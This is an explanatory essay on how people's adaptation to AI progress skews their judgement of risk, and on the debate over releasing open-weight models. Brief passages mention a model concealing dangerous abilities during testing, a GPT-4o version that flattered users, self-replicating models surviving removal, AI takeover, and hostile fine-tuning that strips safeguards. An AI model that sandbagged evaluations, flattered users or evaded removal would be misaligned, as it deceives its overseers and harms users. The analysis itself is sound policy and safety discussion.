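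Studies that follow the same people for years have found more mixed results. Diener and colleagues describe German data in which marriage made people happier for a short time before they adapted. Widows and widowers took about eight years to recover almost completely. People who divorced or lost their jobs reported lasting drops in satisfaction. In other long-running surveys, people with the most severe disabilities were 1.2 standard deviations less satisfied than before they became disabled, and showed very little sign of adapting over about seven years.

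A larger study also found a different result for lottery winners. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (2020), Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini surveyed Swedish players 5 to 22 years after a big draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than similar players who had not won, and the difference did not fade. The effect on their happiness was significantly smaller. So people can keep judging that a change was good for them even if it does much less for how happy they feel, a distinction that matters for judgements about AI.

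### Three similar effects

Suppose a developer has used Kimi K3.1 Pro every day for a month and no longer finds it remarkable. The developer may have adapted, so that the same model gives less pleasure than it did at first. But there are at least three other explanations:

- The developer tried Claude Fable 5.2 last week, and Kimi seems weak next to it. This is a contrast effect. The 1978 study separated it from adaptation, and suggested that the thrill of winning a fortune makes ordinary pleasures seem dull by comparison.
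- The developer learned to program in 2026 and has never worked without AI agents. What would have astonished a programmer in 2020 is this person's idea of normal, which is called a shifting baseline.
- The developer used to think that fixing bugs took intelligence, but decided otherwise once a model could do it. The historian Pamela McCorduck observed that people have done this throughout the history of AI. Chess is a familiar example.

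These effects lead to different mistakes. After adaptation or contrast, a developer feels differently about the model but could still list accurately what it can do. A developer with a shifted baseline may not know how much has changed. Someone who has redefined intelligence may say that a model "isn't really intelligent" while knowing that it can find security flaws, and only that ability matters for safety.

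Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, described something like a shifting baseline in his own thinking. In *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* (Gleave, 2025), he said he had come to take reasoning models for granted and was shocked to realise that they had been widely available for only about a year. He had known the relevant facts all along. This is one anecdote, but it comes from someone whose job includes keeping track of what AI can do.

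### Does satisfaction with AI grow logarithmically?

Ganuthula, Balaraman and Vohra (2025), in *Hedonic Adaptation in the Age of AI*, try to explain why users do not seem to become much happier as models improve. They propose that

S(C) = k log(C) + b,

where C is a model's capability, S is the user's satisfaction, and k and b depend on the context. Under this formula, every doubling of capability adds the same amount of satisfaction. Going from 1 to 2 would please a user as much as going from 50 to 100, although the second step is fifty times as large. The idea comes from research on the senses, which suggests that people notice ratios more than differences. A lamp makes a big difference in a dark room and hardly any in a bright one.

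Ganuthula and colleagues expect satisfaction to rise quickly at first, then more slowly, then level off, with an occasional jump when a model does something really new. They think early adopters will lose interest faster than latecomers. In their second formula, a user's expectations move part of the way towards the model's current capability in each period.

Ganuthula and colleagues do not test either formula with data. They call their model "heuristic", label all their graphs hypothetical, and acknowledge that few studies have followed users of AI over time. As indirect evidence, they cite a study in which people's use of ChatGPT fell over eight months. This fits the theory but has many other possible explanations. Students might have finished their courses or found a tool they liked better. They also cite Clark and colleagues as showing that satisfaction with AI assistants levels off,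 but that study was about how well people can tell machine-written text from human writing.

More fundamentally, the first formula describes diminishing returns, not hedonic adaptation. If capability doubled every year, satisfaction would rise by the same amount every year and never return to its earlier level. Only the second formula describes people getting used to anything. The first also requires a scale on which "twice as capable" means something, and AI has no such scale. GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch AI's index, but a model that scored 75 would not be half as good.

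### A simple model of getting used to progress

The second formula is more useful. The following example uses illustrative numbers to show what it implies. Suppose capability rises by g points every quarter, and a developer's expectation then moves a fraction a of the way towards the new level. The improvement the developer feels is the remaining gap between capability and expectation.

If the gap is D, it grows to D + g when a better model arrives, then shrinks to (1 − a)(D + g) as the developer gets used to it. It stops changing when

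D = (1 − a)(D + g), which gives D = g(1 − a)/a.

The table starts with a developer whose expectation matches what models can do. If capability then rises by 3.75 points a quarter and the developer's expectation moves halfway toward it each time, the gap between them settles at 3.75 points.

| Time | Rise in capability | Rise in expectation | Felt improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7.50 | 4.69 | 2.81 |
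| 1 year | 15.00 | 11.48 | 3.52 |
| 2 years | 30.00 | 26.26 | 3.74 |
| 3 years | 45.00 | 41.25 | 3.75 |

A developer who had already reached the steady gap would feel the same 3.75-point improvement for all three years, while capability rose by 45 points. For comparison, the gap between open and closed models averaged 8 points on Epoch AI's index in early 2026.

In this model, how impressed someone feels depends on how fast AI is improving, not on how good it is. If progress slowed by half, the felt improvement would eventually halve too, and developers might say AI had stalled even though it was still gaining 7.5 points a year. Someone who returned after ignoring AI for a year would at first feel a gap of 18.75 points, compared with the 7.5 a colleague feels on the day of an ordinary release.

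The result depends heavily on how quickly people adapt. If expectations move a fifth of the way each quarter, the gap settles at 15 points, and if they move four-fifths of the way, the gap is less than one point. Ganuthula and colleagues offer no measurement to show which is closer to the truth.

The developer in this example has made no factual mistake and could look up the test scores and correctly report that capability had risen by 45 points. They would misjudge the model only if they used their own excitement to estimate what it could do. The formula doesn't cover whether developers do this, so answering that question requires studies of real developers.

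### What happened when METR timed developers

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR (2025) compared developers' impressions with how long their work took. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one, with equal odds. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

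For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the average results work out like this:

- Before starting, the developers expected to need 76 minutes with AI.
- After the study, they believed they had needed 80.
- They had really needed 119.

The 95% interval for the last figure runs from 102 to 139 minutes, so AI probably slowed the developers down, though perhaps only slightly. Outside experts predicted the result less accurately than the developers did, with economists expecting 61 minutes and machine learning experts 62. The developers' overall impression was inconsistent with the times they themselves had recorded for each task.

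The developers overestimated how much AI helped them, and they barely corrected this with experience, even though each completed about 15 tasks. This is the opposite of the usual worry about adaptation, which is that developers become numb to what AI can do. Becker and colleagues warn against assuming that AI slows down most programmers. These developers knew their projects very well, and the projects had unusually strict standards.

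The result also soon became outdated. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) studied 57 developers, including ten from the first trial. With AI, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

METR thinks that AI was probably speeding developers up by then, and by more than these figures suggest. Many developers did not want to work without AI, even for $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. The trial therefore missed much of the work in which AI helped most. METR learned this largely by asking the developers,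 whose impressions were good evidence of what had gone wrong with the experiment even though they were a poor measure of time saved.

*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, says the follow-up left the estimate for the original developers essentially unchanged, but METR's own figures show it moving from 19% slower to 18% faster. The review is more useful in explaining why developers may feel more productive than their teams are. It describes data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers, in which individual gains persisted while review time, bugs and incidents grew several times faster. A programmer who finishes early notices the time saved, but a colleague may have to check and fix the code.

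METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable AI made their work, the median answer was lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could examine published work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial.

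The survey shows little sign that users were becoming numb to new capabilities. The median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times a year later. People with more experience of AI tools reported larger gains, whereas Ganuthula and colleagues expect early adopters to lose interest first. However, this may be because people who gain more from AI use it more. Respondents also compared their work with what they would have done without AI, a baseline that stays fixed as models improve, so a developer can find each new model less exciting and still know that working without AI would be painful.

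None of these studies measured whether developers who judge open models get used to them, so the claim that developers have become numb to these models is a guess. To test it, researchers would need to follow the same developers for months and ask them separately how pleased they were with a model, what they thought it could do and how dangerous they thought it was.

### When users said that a model had got worse

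Users of AI models often complain that a model has become stupider since it came out. Adaptation seems like an obvious explanation, because people might mistake their own boredom with a model for a decline in its abilities. When the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Amodei about these complaints in November 2024, Amodei replied that they were constant and that the models mostly did not change.

Sometimes the users are right. *The Claude Code Nerf*, a blog post, describes two changes that Anthropic made to its programming tool without mentioning them in the release notes. On 9 February 2026, the company began letting Claude Opus 4.6 set its own thinking time at each step. On 3 March, it lowered the tool's default effort from high to medium.

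Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chipmaker AMD, analysed 6,852 session files that Claude Code had saved on her computer and worked out when its behaviour had deteriorated. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, confirmed the changes and conceded that the model had sometimes done no reasoning before acting. Users who blamed the model were right that the service had got worse but wrong about the cause, because the model's weights had not changed.

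In an earlier case, according to the blog, Anthropic traced complaints from August and September 2025 to three infrastructure bugs and admitted that its own tests had missed the decline. Claude was good at recovering from individual mistakes, so it still passed the tests, but people doing long jobs ran into many small failures. In 2026, a daily public benchmark also showed nothing wrong. Users' impressions were more accurate than the tests both times. The blog also predicts that companies will probably downgrade almost any AI tool within six months, but a handful of cases cannot establish that.

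The worked example above helps separate real declines from imagined ones. A developer who has adapted expects almost everything the model can do, so even a small drop will disappoint them. If the steady gap between performance and expectation is 3.75 points, a new setting that lowered performance by 5 points would leave the model 1.25 points below expectation. It would seem broken to the developer, although it would still be 10 points better than the models of a year earlier.

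If the service does not change, though, expectation in the example gradually rises towards capability but never exceeds it. Adaptation can therefore make a model seem dull, but cannot by itself make it seem worse than before. Someone who wrongly reports a decline has probably given the model harder tasks, had a run of bad luck or begun to notice faults that were always there.

Users may judge a model more accurately after their first enthusiasm fades and they notice faults they had missed. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the writer Thane Ruthenis, who was at first impressed by how dense and intelligent some summaries by the AI tool Deep Research seemed. Ruthenis later decided that most of them were "AI slop" in a pleasant style, and was no longer impressed. Ruthenis also suspects that developers can make a model feel smarter just by giving it a more appealing personality.

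Arguments about whether a model has declined are easier to settle when the model is open. Anyone who keeps a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro, along with the software and settings used to run it, can give it the same tasks next year. If the results are as good as before, the model has not declined. Users of a closed service have to rely on the company or on logs like Laurenzo's. People who use an open model through a host have a similar problem, because the host may switch to a compressed version without telling them.

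### Does getting used to models hide a danger?

Someone who fears open models could argue that developers use these models every day and get used to each new ability, so a model that would have alarmed them three years ago now seems ordinary. On this argument, their opinion that open models pose no existential threat deserves little trust.

Some of this is plausible, because people often judge a risk partly by how they feel about it, a habit that the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues call the affect heuristic. A developer who has stopped feeling awe might therefore stop worrying. OpenAI hesitated to publish GPT-2 in 2019, yet anyone can now download GLM-5.3, which can build working attacks on a web browser.

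People can also become calmer because they have learned something. They may worry less about disinformation, for example, after seeing that propagandists still struggle to reach people and be believed. It helps to ask what new fact changed someone's mind. If a developer can only answer that models like this have been around for months, that is a weak reason to worry less, particularly if the dangerous use is rare.

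Hedonic adaptation is also a theory about satisfaction, not beliefs. A developer can find a model boring and still think it could help someone attack a hospital. Boredom does not explain why some of the best-known sceptics think today's open models will not end humanity. danielms and Scott Alexander, who both fear much more powerful AI, point to the limits of current models and the cost of improving them. Those arguments may be wrong, but showing that developers are jaded would not refute them.

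Even without adaptation, everyday use would be a poor guide to danger. Most developers never ask a model to break into a company's network or find out why a virus won't grow in the lab. They also want a model that works nearly every time, while an attacker may need only one success. A model that succeeded at some attack in 5% of attempts would seem useless to most people, but if the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 would be about 92% (1 − 0.95^50). A newcomer who tried the model a few times would be no more alarmed than someone who had used it for a year.

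Even if getting used to a model did cause a developer to believe it was harmless, the belief could still be true. Knowing where the belief came from helps other people judge how much to rely on it.

Suppose, for illustration, that a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and that a careful evaluator and a developer who has grown used to new capabilities both call it harmless. Each would say this of about 95% of harmless models, but the evaluator would also say it of about 20% of dangerous models, and the developer of about 90%. The evaluator's verdict alone should lower the chance of danger from 10% to about 2.3%, while the developer's alone should lower it only to about 9.5%.

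Reassurance from developers who have grown used to a model's capabilities is therefore almost no evidence that it is safe. But the weakness of that reassurance is no reason to raise the estimate above 10%, because a claim that the model is dangerous still needs evidence about the model.

The same test applies to people who are alarmed. A new model can look most impressive on its first day, before anyone has found where it fails. Ruthenis, for example, misjudged Deep Research at first and corrected the error after becoming familiar with it. There is no general reason to trust a first reaction more than a later one.

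Impressions are even less helpful for judging the risk of extinction. As far as we know, nobody has used an open model that could end humanity, so nobody has had the chance to get used to one. But people can get used to steps that might lead there, such as AI agents breaking into companies, or developers admitting that they cannot rule out their models helping with weapons.

The more serious danger is that people will raise the level of ability they consider dangerous as models improve. Gleave argues that this threshold might reasonably rise as society becomes better prepared, but should not rise just because someone has released a more capable model. If it did, the total risk could keep growing without anyone deciding to accept it, as it can when developers compare each release only with the last one. This could happen even if every new model still delighted or frightened people.

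### Checks that do not depend on impressions

The simplest protection is to decide what would count as dangerous before seeing the results. For loss of control, evaluators could write down that a model crosses the line if its copies find new machines by themselves and survive a week of attempts to remove them. They would also have to fix how many attempts the model gets, the computing budget and how much the testers may help. If a model then crossed the line, its developer could still argue that the line was in the wrong place, but would have to give a reason other than being used to such models, such as better defences. Whether crossing a line should prevent a release also depends on the benefits of releasing the model.

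Comparing scores on an old test can show people who find today's models ordinary how much models have improved. Gleave recalls that models did little better than guessing on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when it came out in 2023. By late 2025, the best models scored 90% or more.

However, an old test stops being informative once models approach full marks. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, nearly matches GPT-6 Astra on GPQA-Diamond but falls far behind it on Terminal-Bench-Science. Evaluators therefore also need harder tests, and should run some older models on them to compare results across years. The tests should include long tasks, since short ones can miss the kind of decline that Claude's users noticed.

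Developers can also check their own judgment by writing down which tasks they expect a new model to complete before they try it, then counting how often they were wrong and in which direction. If they keep expecting too little, they have probably stopped noticing progress. Repeatedly expecting too much is the mistake the programmers made in METR's first trial.

Open weights would allow a more direct test. Researchers could ask developers to rate a model's answers when the model is released, then have them rate the same answers a year later, unlabelled and mixed with answers from newer models. Because the answers would be identical, a lower rating would mean that the developers had changed. The researchers could then run the saved model on new tasks and ask the same developers to predict how it would do. If the ratings had fallen but the predictions were still accurate, the developers would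 be less impressed by the model but still able to judge what it can do.

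## How should the danger of a release be weighed against the benefits of openness?

Publishing a model that helps people make weapons could still lower the total danger to humanity if it made AI takeover less likely. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that releasing the first open models able to help amateurs make biological weapons would probably lower the total danger in this way, even though he expected their release to cause about 100,000 deaths a year. His conclusion depends on benefits of openness that nobody has measured.

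### Can openness make humanity safer?

Outside researchers can do much more with a model's weights than with a paid account. They can watch the activity inside the model, retrain it to see whether an unwanted behavior returns, or remove its refusals to learn what it can really do. Tse and colleagues point out that some research on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, needs this access. DeepSeek R1, for example, let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Stephen Casper of MIT, the paper's first author, said in a talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025), that spreading power and enabling safety research might be necessary for any good future with AI.

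But safety researchers may not need the largest open models. A commenter on Greenblatt's essay looked for safety research that used the full versions of DeepSeek's R1 and V3 and found little. Researchers mostly used models with 8 or 32 billion parameters, and models of that size would become dangerous later than the largest ones. Someone replied that people also used a 70-billion-parameter model and would gradually move to bigger ones. If the commenter is right, a rule that kept only the largest models closed would preserve most of the research benefit. Companies could also give vetted researchers deeper access to closed models, but the companies might then exclude their critics.

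Open models also give defenders tools that no supplier can take away. Hugging Face's staff relied on one to investigate the July break-in after closed models refused to help. But attackers get the same model on the same day, and in biology they may be able to use it much faster than anyone can distribute a vaccine. Tse and colleagues accept that an open release lowers the overall risk only if defences improve faster than the models do and faster than attackers obtain them. That is more plausible for software, where defenders can sometimes distribute a fix within days.

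Some people fear that closed AI could leave the best systems with a few companies or governments, one of which might use its systems to seize power permanently. A country that can download a strong open model at least does not need a foreign company's permission to use it. But whoever owns the largest data centres can run far more copies, and the best closed models are still months ahead of open ones. Open weights therefore seem to protect better against an ordinary monopoly than against a coup by whoever controls the strongest system.

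### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt wrote *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic had said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Greenblatt compared what would happen if developers published the weights of models that really could do this with what would happen if all such models were closed and had good safeguards.

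He estimated that the open models would cause around 100,000 extra deaths a year on average. The number would be far lower in most years, because the average comes mainly from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. He thought open models would raise the annual chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year (0.001 × 30 million). To reach 100,000, the increase would have to be about three times as large, or there would have to be some chance of a much worse pandemic.

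Greenblatt calls the 0.1% estimate quite uncertain because it depends on how many bioterrorists are at least slightly competent. One commenter thought it was too low. Another doubted that there were many such people, since terrorists rarely attempt even the cheap and damaging attacks they could already carry out. Greenblatt answered that a few slightly competent attempts would be enough to justify a probability that low. He also worries that one well-publicised attack could inspire others, as mass shootings seem to in the United States.

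He valued each life at $1 million to $10 million, partly to allow for wider economic damage, which put the cost at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. For publishing the weights to be justified on economic grounds alone, it would have to raise GDP by about 0.1% to 1% more than releasing the same model closed would. He doubted that it would.

He gives much more weight to AI takeover, which he thinks has roughly a 30% chance of happening. He thinks takeover and other causes will kill perhaps 20% of people in expectation. Open models could reduce this danger by helping safety researchers outside the companies and by showing the public what AI can do. Greater awareness might also make it harder for people to carry out a coup with AI. But open models also help outsiders make AI more capable, which he thinks is probably harmful. He adds, more speculatively, that they could slow progress by reducing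 the profits of the biggest AI companies and therefore investment in them.

A rough calculation shows why he can accept so many deaths. Twenty per cent of 8.2 billion people is about 1.6 billion. To make up for 100,000 deaths, open models would have to reduce that expected toll by only one part in 16,000, which is like lowering the chance of takeover from 30% to 29.998%. Someone who thought the danger was thirty times smaller would need a reduction of about one part in 550.

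The same arithmetic is also a reason for caution. If open models increased the danger of takeover by one part in 16,000, they would cause twice as many expected deaths as Greenblatt's estimate for biological weapons alone. The answer therefore depends mostly on whether open models raise or lower the danger of takeover, and that effect is tiny and unmeasured. Greenblatt believes they probably lower it, but says he has not fully justified this.

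His commenters suggested ways a release could be harmful. A surge in bioterrorism might keep society from thinking clearly just when it had to make important decisions about AI. A country such as North Korea might retrain an open model to give it dangerous abilities. A model might also conceal its dangerous abilities during testing, so that its developer released it without knowing about them.

Greenblatt concludes that publishing models at this level would probably do more good than harm. He doesn't campaign for publication, because it would mean "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. He thinks a company that published such a model would be acting unilaterally and aggressively unless an impartial, legitimate body had made the decision. But he thinks people who worry mainly about takeover should not campaign against such releases either, because open models are popular and opposing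 them would use up political influence. He would rather press companies to test their models properly and keep their safety promises.

But he expects open weights to do more harm than good once models can speed up progress in AI algorithms by about 1.5 times, or can copy themselves and survive without human help. He is less certain about models that significantly speed up bioweapons research, but thinks releasing their weights would probably be harmful too. So far, researchers have seen open models copy themselves only under easy conditions.

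Greenblatt compared a world with such open models to one without them. If Kimi K3 already helps amateurs as much as he supposed, releasing another model of the same ability would add few deaths, but also few benefits.

### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's answer

In July 2026, the press reported that some American officials were considering stopping US companies from using Chinese open models. Technology companies responded with an open letter dated 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 250 companies and other organisations, including Nvidia, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Hugging Face, have now signed it.

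Much of the letter is about business. The signatories argue that open models make AI cheaper, increase competition and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They want the government to help start-ups and researchers get computing power and avoid "premature restrictions". They defend distillation as a common technique but accept that targeted legal measures should deal with unlawful copying from closed models.

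Some opponents of a ban on publishing model weights concede that developers lose control of the weights once they are published, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They also say that open models let many people look for flaws and develop safeguards, as happens with open-source software.

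The comparison with software is only partly right. A programmer who finds a flaw in open code can publish a correction that most users will want to install, but someone who wants a model's help with a weapon will not install a correction that makes the model refuse. The signatories also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That works for harms that start small, but protections against extinction have to be in place before the harm can be demonstrated. The letter does not mention biological weapons or AI takeover.

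Anthropic did not sign. In the statement Anthropic published in reply, Amodei wrote that the company had never called for a ban, and he described open models without dangerous abilities as "a public good". He argued that keeping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect US AI companies from competition but would do nothing about attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He asked for three measures instead:

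- The United States should not sell China advanced chips or the equipment to make them, and should stop smuggling. Amodei thinks China cannot build more powerful models than America's without US chips.
- It should act against large-scale distillation, which he says can bring Chinese developers within a few months of American ones even though they have fewer chips.
- All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to pass through safety testing for cyberattacks, biology and alignment before release. He welcomed industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

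The two sides agree on more than the dispute suggested. Amodei accepts the letter's points about access, customers' control and, at least for some uses, competition. He also agrees that the law should deal with distillation in a targeted way. He does not accept that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or that wide access necessarily favours defenders, and he wants to settle both questions by testing.

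However, his statement does not say what should happen to a model that does badly in the tests. A closed model with dangerous knowledge might pass because of its filters and monitoring, which an open model could not rely on. If developers could not release models that failed, mandatory testing would effectively ban the most capable open models. That might be the right policy, but many of the letter's signatories would probably oppose it. Amodei also says testing would have to be global to be effective. He thinks China might cooperate, because it too would suffer from biological weapons made with AI.

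Both sides would profit from what they recommend. Nvidia sells more chips when many companies run their own models, and many other signatories host open models or build products on them. HuffPost's *Huang's Return To Nvidia Brings Open-Weight AI Debate To Forefront In Washington* points out that Anthropic and OpenAI make money by selling access to closed models. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, and limits on chips and distillation would hold back some of its cheapest competitors. But financial interest does not explain every position. OpenAI signed the letter, and Amodei opposed a ban that would have helped his company.

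### Deciding when weights should stay closed

A developer could decide in advance which abilities would keep it from publishing a model. Tse and colleagues argue that these limits should be lower for open models than for closed ones, because the developer can't exclude dangerous users or add filters later. They sort models into three zones:

| Zone | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Green | Publishes the weights, after checking that the risk would stay acceptable even if people modified the model |
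| Yellow | Releases the model gradually, or only to approved users |
| Red | Suspends the release until it has assessed the model again |

A model's zone depends partly on how well society could cope with misuse. For instance, the same model might be safer to release once DNA suppliers screen their orders.

This is sensible but leaves a lot of room for wishful thinking. Tse and colleagues do not say how much lower the limits for open models should be, and they recommend "a holistic judgment" instead of a separate test for each factor. A developer that badly wants to publish could easily judge its own model green. Greenblatt's limits are more specific, but it would be hard to measure whether a model had sped up research by 1.5 times.

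The developer also has to test what an attacker could turn the model into. OpenAI did this by deliberately training gpt-oss to be harmful. Tse and colleagues want testers to try other changes too, such as compressing the model, merging it with another or editing its weights directly. They cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous abilities more in larger models, so a test of the unmodified model would be most misleading for the biggest releases. Outsiders often cannot tell how well developers have done this testing. Casper and colleagues checked recent popular open models and found little consistent or detailed reporting of safety measures.

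Staged access gives a developer time to reconsider a release. Z.AI gave GLM-5.3 first to vetted security partners, then to more users through its own service, and published the weights last. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that it also warned organisations about flaws in their systems. Until the weights are published, a developer can still withdraw a faulty model, as OpenAI did in April 2025 with a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged self-harm. But staging mostly delays the danger. Anyone can now use GLM-5.3 to build attacks on browsers, so the delay helped only if defenders used it to fix flaws.

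A developer could also publish most of a model but keep some of its layers on its own computers. Users would then need the developer's service to run the whole model, so the developer could deny some of them access. Users would also lose some benefits of open models, such as being able to run them offline. Casper says researchers still have to make such split models secure, efficient and competitive.

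### Which safeguards survive release?

Most safeguards do not survive determined tampering for long. According to Casper, the best safeguards that developers add after the main training withstand a few dozen small weight updates during hostile fine-tuning, or a couple of hundred at most. "Unlearning" methods are meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, but often only hide it. Tse and colleagues report that researchers broke leading methods by fine-tuning models on as few as ten unrelated examples.

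Developers have had better results when they removed dangerous material from the training data, so the model never learned it. In one experiment, Casper and researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford filtered out information about biological hazards. The resulting models were about ten times as resistant to harmful retraining as models with safeguards added afterwards. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. It also removed many harmless documents, though Tse and colleagues report that such filtering has not made models worse at unrelated tasks.

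Filtering did not work as well for gpt-oss. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* suggests that the results may depend on how developers filter, but developers often do not publish enough detail to compare methods. Filtering seems to work when it removes material about an entire scientific or engineering field. It has worked poorly for narrow scientific topics and for simple tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. It may be especially hard to use against hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

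Even if dangerous material is carefully filtered out of a model's training data, the model can still use that material when someone supplies it. An attacker could retrain the model on the papers that were removed, or paste them into a prompt. A trained biologist would know which papers to use, so filtering probably protects better against novices than against experts.

Greenblatt guesses that filtering and unlearning could reduce the risk from open models by a factor of two or three. On his figures, that would prevent between 50,000 and 67,000 expected deaths a year. He expects more from checks on orders for custom DNA. He thinks that if suppliers had good screening software and properly verified their customers, they could remove most of the danger from models that help amateurs, though not from models that help design new weapons.

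Researchers are also trying to confine dangerous knowledge to separate modules during training, so that developers can leave those modules out of the published model. Amodei calls work on this by Anthropic and AE Studio promising. Tse and colleagues note that researchers have so far demonstrated the approach only at small scale.

### What the rules require in December 2026

No US federal rule appears to require developers to test an open model before publishing it. In June, President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary programme in which companies submit advanced models for government review. On 4 August, officials told companies that the programme would not cover Chinese open models, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. American open models are also exempt, as Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US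 frontier model review*. The government might review open models later if their abilities improve sharply, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

The exemption is close to the opposite of what Amodei wanted, because it covers exactly the models that a developer cannot correct or withdraw after release. In November, a White House official told Reuters that the administration's policy was "strong support" for open-weight models.

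American officials have been more willing to act against the use of Chinese models. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* describes a proposal to make companies reveal on their websites which Chinese models they use. Disclosure might embarrass some companies into switching, but it would not stop anyone from downloading a model. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put Chinese open-model companies on its trade blacklist over distillation.

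The European Union's AI Act requires more. It allows open releases and exempts most open models from some paperwork, but not models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a threshold the largest open models probably exceed. Tse and colleagues list the resulting duties, which include evaluating the model, testing it against attacks, reporting serious incidents and maintaining cybersecurity. Someone who modifies a published model takes on a provider's duties if the changes significantly affect its abilities or risks. These rules can bind a company that sells a modified model in Europe, but a criminal is unlikely to follow them.

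China is considering controls on the release itself. In August, Webster (2026) noted in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that President Xi Jinping had called for both openness and control, and thought the government had not yet decided how to balance them. On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports, and invited comments until 15 November (China's Ministry of Commerce, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理*, 2026). It is unclear whether the ministries have since adopted the list.

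The proposal would ban exports of AI technology for generating and altering malicious code, and restrict exports of AI technology for finding security flaws. It would also restrict exports of the core technology of some very large or leading models. These include models with at least 2 trillion parameters, such as Kimi K3, if their developers trained them on data that China considers important to national security or the economy, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*.

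The rules would treat open releases more leniently. They would not cover technology that is already public, and developers could get automatic licences to open-source restricted AI technology, as Xie and Huang (2026) report in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*. The government could therefore keep a record of such releases while letting most of them go ahead. It would have to intervene before the first publication, because the rules would no longer cover the technology once it was public. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise argues that export controls work only when applied at the right points.

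A part of the Chinese notice that took effect immediately requires companies to register before they transfer any of the listed technologies abroad or license them for use there. This requirement applies until the new list comes into force. The notice does not mention publishing weights separately, but an open licence lets people abroad use the model, so developers may have to register open-weight releases.

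Chinese developers have already become more cautious. Alibaba did not publish the weights of its latest flagship model, and Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking abilities of Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing them. Anyone with the weights can try to train those abilities back in, so how long the reductions last will depend on how the companies made them.
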